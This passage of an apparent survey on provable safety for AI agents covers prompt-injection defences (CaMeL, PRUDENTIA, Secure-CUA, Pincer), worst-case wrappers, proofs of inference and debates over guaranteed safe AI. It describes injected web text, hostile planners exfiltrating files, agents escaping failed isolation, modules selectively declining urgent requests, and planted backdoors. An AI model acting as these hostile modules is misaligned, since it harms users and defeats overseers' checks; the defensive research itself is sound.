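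Protection can make an agent more useful when attacks are present. On WASP, a benchmark that puts malicious instructions into web pages, PRUDENTIA with o1 completed 85.4% of the tasks on a simulated GitLab site and needed no approvals. The unprotected agent completed 62.5%, because the injected text often disrupted it. But the only legitimate tasks were posting a comment and upvoting a post, neither of which requires reading the hidden text.

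The extra steps make PRUDENTIA slower and more expensive to run. With GPT-4o, it cost about 4 to 6 US cents per AgentDojo task, roughly 4 to 10 times as much as the agent with checks only, and took about twice as many turns. Kolluri and colleagues had not yet tried to reduce this overhead.

They also assume that the user judges every request correctly. In practice, people who see many requests start approving them without reading them, which is one reason to prefer 7 approvals to 52.

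### Later designs from 2026

*SPA* (2026), a system for agents that keep information from one request to the next, shows that stopping the last few attacks can greatly reduce usefulness. Its planner, like CaMeL's, commits to a plan first. Without label checks, the best version completed 53.0% of AgentDojo tasks, and four attacks succeeded, all in banking. With the checks, none of 949 attacks succeeded, but completion fell to 29.0%. The checks stopped about 53% of all trials, usually because a plan passed untrusted data to a tool that accepts only trusted data.

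Part of this loss comes from the rule that labels can only become more restrictive. Once an agent has read an untrusted web page, the system treats everything the agent does afterwards as untrusted, including steps unrelated to the page. *APPA* (2026) has the agent start a temporary copy of itself to read the page. The copy's context becomes untrusted, but the copy can return only an answer in a fixed format and is then discarded. The original agent keeps its original labels.

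*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, reports that planning in advance requires an exact description of what each tool returns, because the planner has to write code for handling a result before seeing one. An ordinary agent can look at the result and adapt. Writing these descriptions is extra work, though it only has to be done once for each set of tools.

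Screens are harder to describe in advance than tool results. CaMeL-CUA, a version of CaMeL for agents that click and type, writes one program for the whole task. It completed only 13.17% of tasks in tests reported in *Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026). *Secure-CUA* proposes a system that writes a new, very small program for every action. If the user wants to copy a customer's review into the "Description" field of a product page, for example, the system writes a separate program for each action in that task.

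1. The system covers the untrusted parts of the screen, such as the review and any advertisements, with labelled placeholders.
2. The planning model looks at the covered screen and writes a program that says what to ask about the hidden content and how to use the answers. Here the program types the text of the review into "Description".
3. A separate model reads the review and returns its text.
4. The system finds the "Description" field on the covered screen and types the text there.

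If the review contains the sentence "paste this into the Title field", the system types that sentence into "Description" along with the rest. Covering the screen in the fourth step also matters, because otherwise a misleading advertisement could make the agent click in the wrong place even after it chose the right field.

Choudhary and colleagues ran 400 tasks from the WebArena benchmark five times with each of three current models: Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Over those 6,000 runs, Secure-CUA completed 53.55% of the tasks and the unprotected agent 55.12%. This loss of 1.57 percentage points is far smaller than the losses on AgentDojo, but the benchmarks contain different tasks, and these runs included no attacks. The guarantee holds only if the application marks as untrusted everything an attacker could have written.

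In *SPIDES* (2026), a protected web-browsing run cost between $0.37 and $1.42, depending on the model, and an unprotected run between $0.17 and $0.66, so protection roughly doubled the price. The agent often opened hidden values, apparently because it couldn't finish the task without them.

### Proofs that a particular model ran

A user whose model runs on somebody else's computer may want to know that the computer's owner didn't swap in a cheaper model or alter the answer. A cryptographic *proof of inference* shows that a stated model produced a given output from a given input, and checking the proof takes much less work than running the model.

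The computer that runs the model also has to produce the proof, which takes much longer than running the model. In 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang reported in *zkLLM* that they could prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes on a graphics processor. The proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. Such a processor needs on the order of a second for the pass itself, so by this rough estimate the proof multiplied the work by about a thousand. An agent that queried such a model eight times during a task could wait two hours for its proofs. A user with the model's weights and a trusted computer would do better to run the model again, which only doubles the work. Proofs are more attractive when the weights are secret or the user has no suitable machine.

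A proof of inference also does not show that the answer is right. If a trained network M₀ recommends the wrong dose, the proof is still valid, because it shows only that M₀ produced that recommendation.

### Whom each guarantee distrusts

The price of a guarantee depends on which part of the system the designer treats as an adversary, and these designs make different choices.

| Design | Treated as adversarial | Trusted |
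|---|---|---|
| Ski-rental rule | The forecasting module | The rule and the prices |
| CaMeL, FIDES, PRUDENTIA | Outside data, such as emails and web pages | The user, the planning model, the tools and the code that applies the policy |
| Secure-CUA | Third-party content on the screen | The user, the application's own interface, the models' weights and the system's software |
| Pincer | The working model's behaviour, outside tools and files | The user, a second model and the system's software |
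| Proof of inference | The computer that runs the model | The checking software and the cryptographic assumptions |

*SPA*, *APPA*, *SPIDES* and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* likewise build their checks around untrusted data. So most of these systems don't provide the guarantee this report began with, ∀M: C[M] ⊨ P, when M is the planning model.

In FIDES, the planner's context is trusted at the start of a task because the planner has read only the user's request. A hostile planner can immediately send money to a stranger, because the policy in the AgentDojo tests allows any payment that the planner decided on in a trusted context. It could also email a confidential file to an outsider, because for most tools that send data, a trusted context overrides the list of permitted readers.

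A stricter policy would always enforce the list of readers. That rule would hold for any planner, since ordinary code works out the labels from the data the planner received. A hostile planner could still signal through its choice of tools. Costa and colleagues applied this policy to only one tool, the one that adds people to a calendar event.

Payments have no such list, so the user would have to approve each one to protect it from a hostile planner. The same goes for every other consequential action. The unprotected agent in Kolluri and colleagues' tests worked this way. Judging by those figures, extending the guarantee to the planner would raise the number of approvals from about 7 to about 52, and the user would have to get all of them right.

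*Pincer* (Rathee, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) hands those approvals to a second model, called a digital twin. The design allows for an attacker taking over the model that does the work, but not for tampering with that model's weights. The working model has to request access to each file or website from the twin, which learns what to permit from the user's instructions and past decisions. The twin never reads the working model's text as written. The system replaces the meaningful words in a request with random-looking codes, so a misleading file name can't sway the twin's decision, but the twin can still recognise a file that the user has approved before.

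Rathee and colleagues aim to guarantee that the twin grants a request only if it would also have granted it without seeing any unprocessed text from the attacker. This protects the twin's decision from outside influence but doesn't show that the decision is right. Pincer therefore replaces one learned model in the trusted computing base with another.

### Does worst-case design waste a reliable module?

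A designer might object that most modules work properly almost all the time, and that treating them as adversaries throws away much of what they can do. The figures for *SPA* support this objection. Four successful attacks in 949 is already a low rate, and eliminating them reduced the completion rate for honest users' tasks by 24 percentage points.

But the low rate was measured on a fixed set of attacks, and a real attacker would study the system and try others. Kolluri and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which researchers got past a dozen defences that only make attacks less likely to succeed.

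Comparing a protected agent with an unprotected one can also be unfair to the protected one. Kolluri and colleagues point out that earlier evaluations gave protected agents no human approvals, while unprotected agents could freely take actions that a careful company would want someone to approve. When neither agent may ask for help or take actions that need approval, PRUDENTIA completes 72.7% of the tasks with GPT-5, and the unprotected agent completes 35.1%. A company that lets its agent pay bills without approval would reject this comparison, but it would also be accepting the risk that approvals were meant to control.

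Ski rental shows that a designer can adjust the price to the module's reliability. Suppose the forecasts are right in a share p of cases and as harmful as possible in the rest. The average ratio is then at most

p(1 + λ) + (1 − p)(1 + 1/λ).

For p of at least one half, this bound is smallest when λ = √((1 − p)/p), where it equals 1 + 2√(p(1 − p)). If the module is right 99% of the time, the best λ is about 0.1 and the average ratio is at most about 1.2. For a skier who trusted the same module completely, the average would be about 2 if the other 1% of forecasts led her to buy skis for a single day, and it would have no limit if they led her to keep renting for years. Even if the 99% figure is wrong because the module behaved well only during testing, the skier who uses λ ≈ 0.1 never pays more than about 11 times the best cost.

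Agents have no single λ, but their designers can decide which actions to check. In the browser tests, Kolluri and colleagues checked clicking, typing and opening addresses against the policy, but not scrolling or opening a new tab.

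## What can an interface guarantee not rule out?

Suppose a hospital's pump has full worst-case protection. Its wrapper C satisfies the specification P with any module M inside, and a small trusted program has checked the proof. Patients can still come to harm for several largely unrelated reasons. The table gives an example of each, for a pump whose controller can also display advice to the nurse.

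| What goes wrong | Example at the pump |
|---|---|
| The specification allows the harmful act | The controller gives 10 units an hour to a patient who needs 3 |
| The specification omits something that matters | Two pumps feed one patient, and each stays within its own limit |
| The module doesn't help | The controller sends nothing, and a patient who needs 7 gets 2 |
| The proof rests on a false assumption | The firmware commands 10, but a faulty motor delivers 14 |
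| No efficient program can recognise the harm | The controller displays bad advice that looks like good advice |

The hospital knowingly accepts the overdose of 10 units, but nobody decided to allow the double dose. The hospital would have forbidden it if anyone had thought of it.

### Harm within the permitted influence

A designer can list everything a module's output can do when that output is a dose, but the effect of advice depends on the person who reads it. Suppose a module helps a doctor decide whether to prescribe a drug. The wrapper lets it pick three studies from an approved library of 45 and displays their summaries unchanged, so the module can't invent or misquote anything. If 5 of the studies favour the drug and 40 don't, the module can still show three that do. Choosing among the 14,190 possible selections conveys less than 14 bits by the earlier counting argument, which is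 enough to reverse the doctor's decision.

One remedy is to remove the module's choice among solutions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the general approach behind the Safeguarded AI programme, in which a system comes with a safety guarantee relative to an explicit model of the world. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a later defence by one of the co-authors, suggests requiring a proof that the module's solution is correct and that no other solution exists. The module can then only give that solution or decline, so it controls at most one bit. Where requiring a unique solution is too strict, the designer can instead cap the amount of information in the choice among solutions.

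A designer can sometimes rephrase a task so that it has one right answer. Many delivery routes may be shorter than 100 kilometres, but if the task is to find the shortest route, with ties broken alphabetically, only one qualifies. This makes the proof harder. The module can show that a route is under 100 kilometres by adding up the distances, but to show that it is the shortest, it must rule out every other route. The doctor's question can't be rephrased this way, because nobody has a formal definition of the three fairest studies. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks what fraction of economically valuable work would remain if AI systems could do only tasks with provably unique solutions. The fraction is probably small, since most of what people ask of language models has many acceptable answers.

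Harm can also build up from steps that are each acceptable. Suppose an agent may ask a staff database for the total salary of any group of ten or more people, a rule meant to keep individual salaries private. It asks for the total of eleven people and gets 561,000, then asks about ten of the same eleven and gets 508,000. Both questions followed the rule, but the agent can subtract to find that the eleventh person earns 53,000.

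A monitor that remembers past questions can prevent this. It treats each answered question as an equation in the unknown salaries. Before answering a new question, it checks whether the new equation, combined with the old ones, would determine any single salary, and refuses if so. The check needs only linear algebra, and a refusal reveals nothing about the salaries because it depends only on the questions. But the agent may still be able to estimate a salary closely. Two agents that pool their answers can also determine a salary exactly unless the monitor tracks both sets of questions.

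This works because a salary is a definite quantity and the monitor can calculate how much the questions together reveal about it. An agent can also talk a customer into a bad investment in small steps, but nobody has an equation for the combined effect of those steps.

### What the specification leaves out

Dalrymple and colleagues explain why a rule against harmful advice is hard to write down. Whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on many kinds of facts about the world, so the specification would need a very detailed model of it. A designer could instead forbid advice that the module *believes* to be harmful, but would then need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm.

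Designers often use a proxy, something easier to measure that normally goes along with what they want. Suppose a clinic lets a module schedule appointments as long as the average wait stays under 30 minutes. If 99 patients wait 5 minutes each and one waits 24 hours, the average is about 19 minutes, so the module has met the specification. A human scheduler would hardly ever produce such a day, so in the clinic's old records the average was a good guide to how well the clinic treated its patients. But a module that searches every possible timetable may well produce such a day. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate to stay reliable, especially when the system is good at planning.

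The clinic could try to learn the specification from examples of what patients and staff prefer. But even unlimited data from most sources wouldn't determine people's preferences uniquely. And if the wrapper uses a learned component to decide what counts as harm, that component becomes part of the trusted computing base.

Defenders of the approach reply partly by narrowing what must be specified. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes specifying which states a system may enter in one particular setting, rather than everything people value. For instance, the clinic could cap each patient's wait at two hours. The same essay suggests using narrow AI systems to look for surprising consequences of a draft specification, such as the 24-hour wait, and showing any they find to the people who wrote it. It also points out that many people can criticize an explicit specification,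 which is harder when the rules exist only as tendencies a model picked up in training.

Dalrymple and colleagues also allow several specifications at once. If three experts give the pump's safe range as 2 to 10, 4 to 12 and 3 to 8, the firmware can enforce the overlap, 4 to 8, which is safe if any one of them is right. But if a fourth expert says 9 to 12, no rate satisfies all four.

All these methods depend on a person or program noticing the omission. Unlike the organisations in the access-control audit, the clinic has no complete formal policy to compare a draft with. A wrapper does not protect against a danger missing from its list.

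### A module that doesn't help

A guarantee that holds for every module must also hold for modules that make no progress toward the goal. The essay recommends separating what a system must avoid from what it must achieve, then treating both as a *reach-avoid problem*, in which the system must reach a goal without entering a forbidden state. A wrapper can often guarantee the "avoid" half for every module, but the "reach" half, like the liveness properties discussed earlier, needs a verified controller or a fallback that can reach the goal by itself.

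Unhelpful behaviour may also be selective. A module that declines 1% of requests looks like an honest one for which 1% are too hard, even if it always declines the urgent ones. The hospital can reduce the damage by having the wrapper log every refusal and pass the request to a person or a second module. It can also replace a module that performs badly, but only if somebody notices. The wrapper can count failures itself when the outputs are matrix products, but poor medical advice may pass for good advice for years.

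Safeguards can give an attacker a new way to stop a service. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) discuss hardware that erases its cryptographic keys when its sensors detect tampering. An attacker who can't steal the keys might still disable the device by triggering the erasure, perhaps with heat. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge this risk. A designer therefore has to decide whether it is worse for an attacker to gain control of the device or for the device to stop working when people need it.

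### False assumptions about machines and the world

A proof about a wrapper assumes that the hardware works and that the module has no route around its interface. In 2026, AI agents being tested at more than one laboratory reached outside systems because their isolation failed.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes Andrew Dickson, a critic who asks how anyone can know that the machine described in a proof is the one in front of them. Its circuits could contain a manufacturing defect or a secret back door. The essay answers that cryptographic authentication can tie a proof to a particular system and show that nobody has altered it since, but accepts that users must also be able to trust the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro would surround a device with sensors for conditions such as temperature, acceleration and electric fields. They want a proof that the sensors would detect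 every physically possible attack, but they list both this proof and provably accurate sensors as unsolved problems.

Guarantees about what happens to the patient require further assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that a specification about inputs and *outcomes*, such as a safe level of the drug in the blood, needs a model of the world, while one about inputs and *outputs*, such as the pump's range of rates, does not.

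They also give a simple rule for a model that may be wrong. If the model fails with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the system is safe for n steps according to the model, then the real system is safe for those steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

Suppose the pump takes one step a minute and ε is one in a million. The bound is then 99.9% for a day but only 59% for a year of 525,600 minutes. If ε is one in a hundred million, the bound for a year is 99.5%. The real pump may do much better than these lower bounds, because not every error in the model harms someone.

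ε is hard to justify. A hospital might estimate it from years of records, but those records would describe patients who received ordinary doses. A hostile controller could choose unusual sequences of doses, each permitted by the wrapper, that push patients into conditions rare in the records, where the model may be much less accurate. The bound therefore holds for every module only if ε holds in every state that a module could bring about.

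Defenders rely mainly on models that set limits on what a system can do, such as keeping the temperature below 50 degrees, without predicting exact values. The shield for the simplified pump used such a model, based only on the assumption that the body removes 1, 2 or 3 units an hour. This kind of model is a *sound overapproximation*, meaning that it includes everything the real system can do and probably some things it can't. Because it doesn't have to be exact, it doesn't require complete measurements of the starting conditions. If the range is too wide, though, no action is provably safe. For example, if the shield had to allow for the body removing anything from 0 to 10 units an hour, no choice of doses could guarantee a level between 3 and 10.

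The designer can also limit how long a guarantee has to last. One proposal from Dalrymple and colleagues is for an operator to deploy a system for a fixed period and then either verify it again or switch it to a safe mode. In the example with ε at one in a million, checking the model again each day would keep each day's bound at 99.9%, but the daily risks would still add up.

### Filters that judge content

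*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some models can produce harmful outputs that no efficient outside filter can distinguish from harmless ones. If a wrapper around such a model passes 95% of harmless outputs, it also passes about 95% of harmful ones, and if it blocks all the harmful ones, it blocks nearly everything.

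The result is about filters that have to evaluate content. The pump's firmware only compares a number with 2 and 10, whether or not the dose is good for the patient, and no module can make it read 400 as 7. A capability machine likewise stops a program from writing to an address, whatever the write is for. Ball and colleagues point out that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. Their theorem concerns cases where the filter has no direct access to the measure of harm, and the proof chooses that measure together with the model. The theorem therefore doesn't apply when the designer has already fixed a specification that a program can check.

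Ball and colleagues also admit that the models in the proof may behave in contrived ways, so the theorem doesn't show that a company's filter will fail on one ordinary model. But a worst-case guarantee must cover every module, including contrived ones. A designer therefore can't prove ∀M: C[M] ⊨ P if P means "no harmful content", harm is this hard to recognise, and C is an efficient filter that lets ordinary answers through.

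Ball and colleagues warn against dismissing artificial examples. They write that people regarded a certain flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain as a theoretical edge case until 2016, when an attacker used it to steal over 60 million dollars. Some artificial examples do become practical attacks, though we can't tell from this case how often.

A wrapper can avoid the problem by passing only outputs that come with a valid proof of safety, instead of blocking those it recognises as harmful. It then rejects many harmless outputs that lack a proof, which the filters in the theorem aren't allowed to do. This approach suits firmware and arithmetic, but not an example from Ball and colleagues, a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the company exclude certain clients. There is no standard way to prove that a business plan is fair.

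### Can provable bounds reach high-stakes uses?

Tegmark and Omohundro think that proof can protect even nuclear weapons and biological laboratories. Their main argument is that no machine, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible or prove something false. People can therefore require a powerful AI system to prove that an action is safe, and check the proof with simple hardware before the action goes ahead, without having to out-think the system. Tegmark and Omohundro call such a checkpoint a *provable contract* and imagine one in every drone, AI chip and DNA synthesis machine.

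They also argue that nothing weaker is enough. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement true in every model of some axioms has a proof from those axioms. A computer has only finitely many states, so if no proof exists that it is safe, there must be some way to make it unsafe, and a sufficiently powerful adversary may find it.

That last step does not always hold. Consider a digital lock that opens with a 128-bit key. The claim "Nobody without the key can open it" cannot be proved, because an intruder might guess the key. But an intruder who tried a trillion keys a second would need about five billion billion years on average. In such cases, cryptographers prove that an attack is very unlikely to succeed. Tegmark and Omohundro allow for bounds on probability in one place, where they ask researchers for ways to prove such bounds for *probabilistic programs*, which express learning and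 inference in terms of probabilities. The argument also assumes that the axioms are true of the machine, which no theorem of logic can establish.

Critics focus on this last point. Dickson argues that a proof can cover only a simplified and uncertain picture of the world. For example, engineers used formal verification on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. This gave them assurance about the program, but not that the landing would succeed or even that the computer had no defective transistor. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody must then show that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather put the effort into listing the specific dangers and asking whether each one is real.

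Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety method depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least lets people examine those beliefs. They also argue that the world can't be hopelessly unpredictable if AI systems can carry out complicated and dangerous plans in it. But a system needs to predict the course of only one harmful plan, whereas a safety proof has to cover every plan the wrapper permits. The designer can make such a proof easier by restricting the module until the world model covers everything it can do.

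Models of physical things can be extremely useful even if they are imperfect. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. But this record is weaker evidence for guarantees against an adversarial module, because a river doesn't search for the weakest beam in a bridge as an adversary would.

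Dickson says the defenders hope to guarantee a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe correctly objects that *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* asks for a bound on the probability of harm. Dickson's claim fits Tegmark and Omohundro better, since they describe hardware that physically cannot violate its contract.

#### The DNA synthesis machine

Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesis machines to run only with a proof of safety. Hatfield-Dodds says this would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because much of the genetic material in the human body is still not understood.

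*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that the machine would not have to simulate a whole person. To guarantee that a virus can't infect people, it could compare each of the virus's proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells, and refuse if any pair might let the virus in. This would be another overapproximation, and it would also block some useful gene therapies. According to the essay, the wider plan that builds on this check is too hard for current capabilities. The guarantee would cover only infection by a virus, so somebody would still have to specify the other ways a DNA sequence could do harm.

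A critic commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls it "risible" to claim that overapproximations can be both sound and useful. The critic approves of monitoring a system while it runs, but says a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless. The second objection is weak, because the guarantee depends on the model and the monitor checks whether the model still holds. For example, the guarantee for the warehouse robot's switch assumed a dry floor, so a sensor that detected a wet floor would help. The sensor would have to react while the robot still had room to stop, and showing that it would requires a separate argument about how fast conditions can change.

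The first objection is partly about evidence, which is limited. The essay cites a Google DeepMind table-tennis robot that learned entirely in simulation. Its designers modeled the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs, which was accurate enough for the robot to beat most human players. But the model's error had no proven limit, and the consequences of a mistake were minor, such as losing a rally.

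#### Where the two sides agree

The two sides disagree less about particular uses than their titles suggest. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends the approach for fields with well-understood science, such as electricity grids and supply chains, but says it doesn't suit chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to write verified software, though not as a replacement for other safety work. He thinks ordinary software won't match machine learning at what machine learning does best.

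Tegmark and Omohundro hope to narrow that gap by turning what a network has learned into code that people can verify. *Provably Safe AI*, a later talk by Tegmark, describes a toy case in which an automatic method examined a network that had learned to add, wrote a Python program for the same task, and proved that the program adds any numbers correctly. It isn't clear what one would prove about a program that recognises pedestrians, because that task, unlike addition, has no short, exact specification.

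Dickson expects better AI to help with finding proofs but sees the greatest difficulties earlier, in writing the model and the specification. According to the essay, AI assistants will probably draft both, and people will audit the results. In the access-control audit, both people and language models often got such drafts wrong. For a patient or a power grid, the auditors would have to check the draft against the real system by experiment.

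### Does judgment have to lie inside the system?

Ball and colleagues instead argue that if there are harmful outputs that no filter can recognise, then safety requires access to a model's internals, and a system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgment.

Ball and colleagues apply this to a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for a "Scientist AI", a system that explains the world without pursuing goals and could act as a guard for more capable agents. A guard weaker than the agent may miss harmful plans. They ask why anyone would use the untrusted agent if a trusted guard were equally capable.

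The dilemma applies when judging an answer takes as much ability as producing it, so it has little force for matrix products or formal proofs, which are easier to check than to produce. Many decisions fall in between, and Ball and colleagues suggest that the only way to find out how harmful some actions are may be to carry them out. Even then, a wrapper can sometimes help by making the module try the action on a small scale or in a form that people can undo.

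Moving judgment inside the module doesn't provide a guarantee either. Somebody still has to check whether that judgment is good, and both tests and inspection can miss a defect that a dishonest trainer planted. So a hospital that needs a module's judgment, and not just a dose within a range, has to care who trained the module and how.
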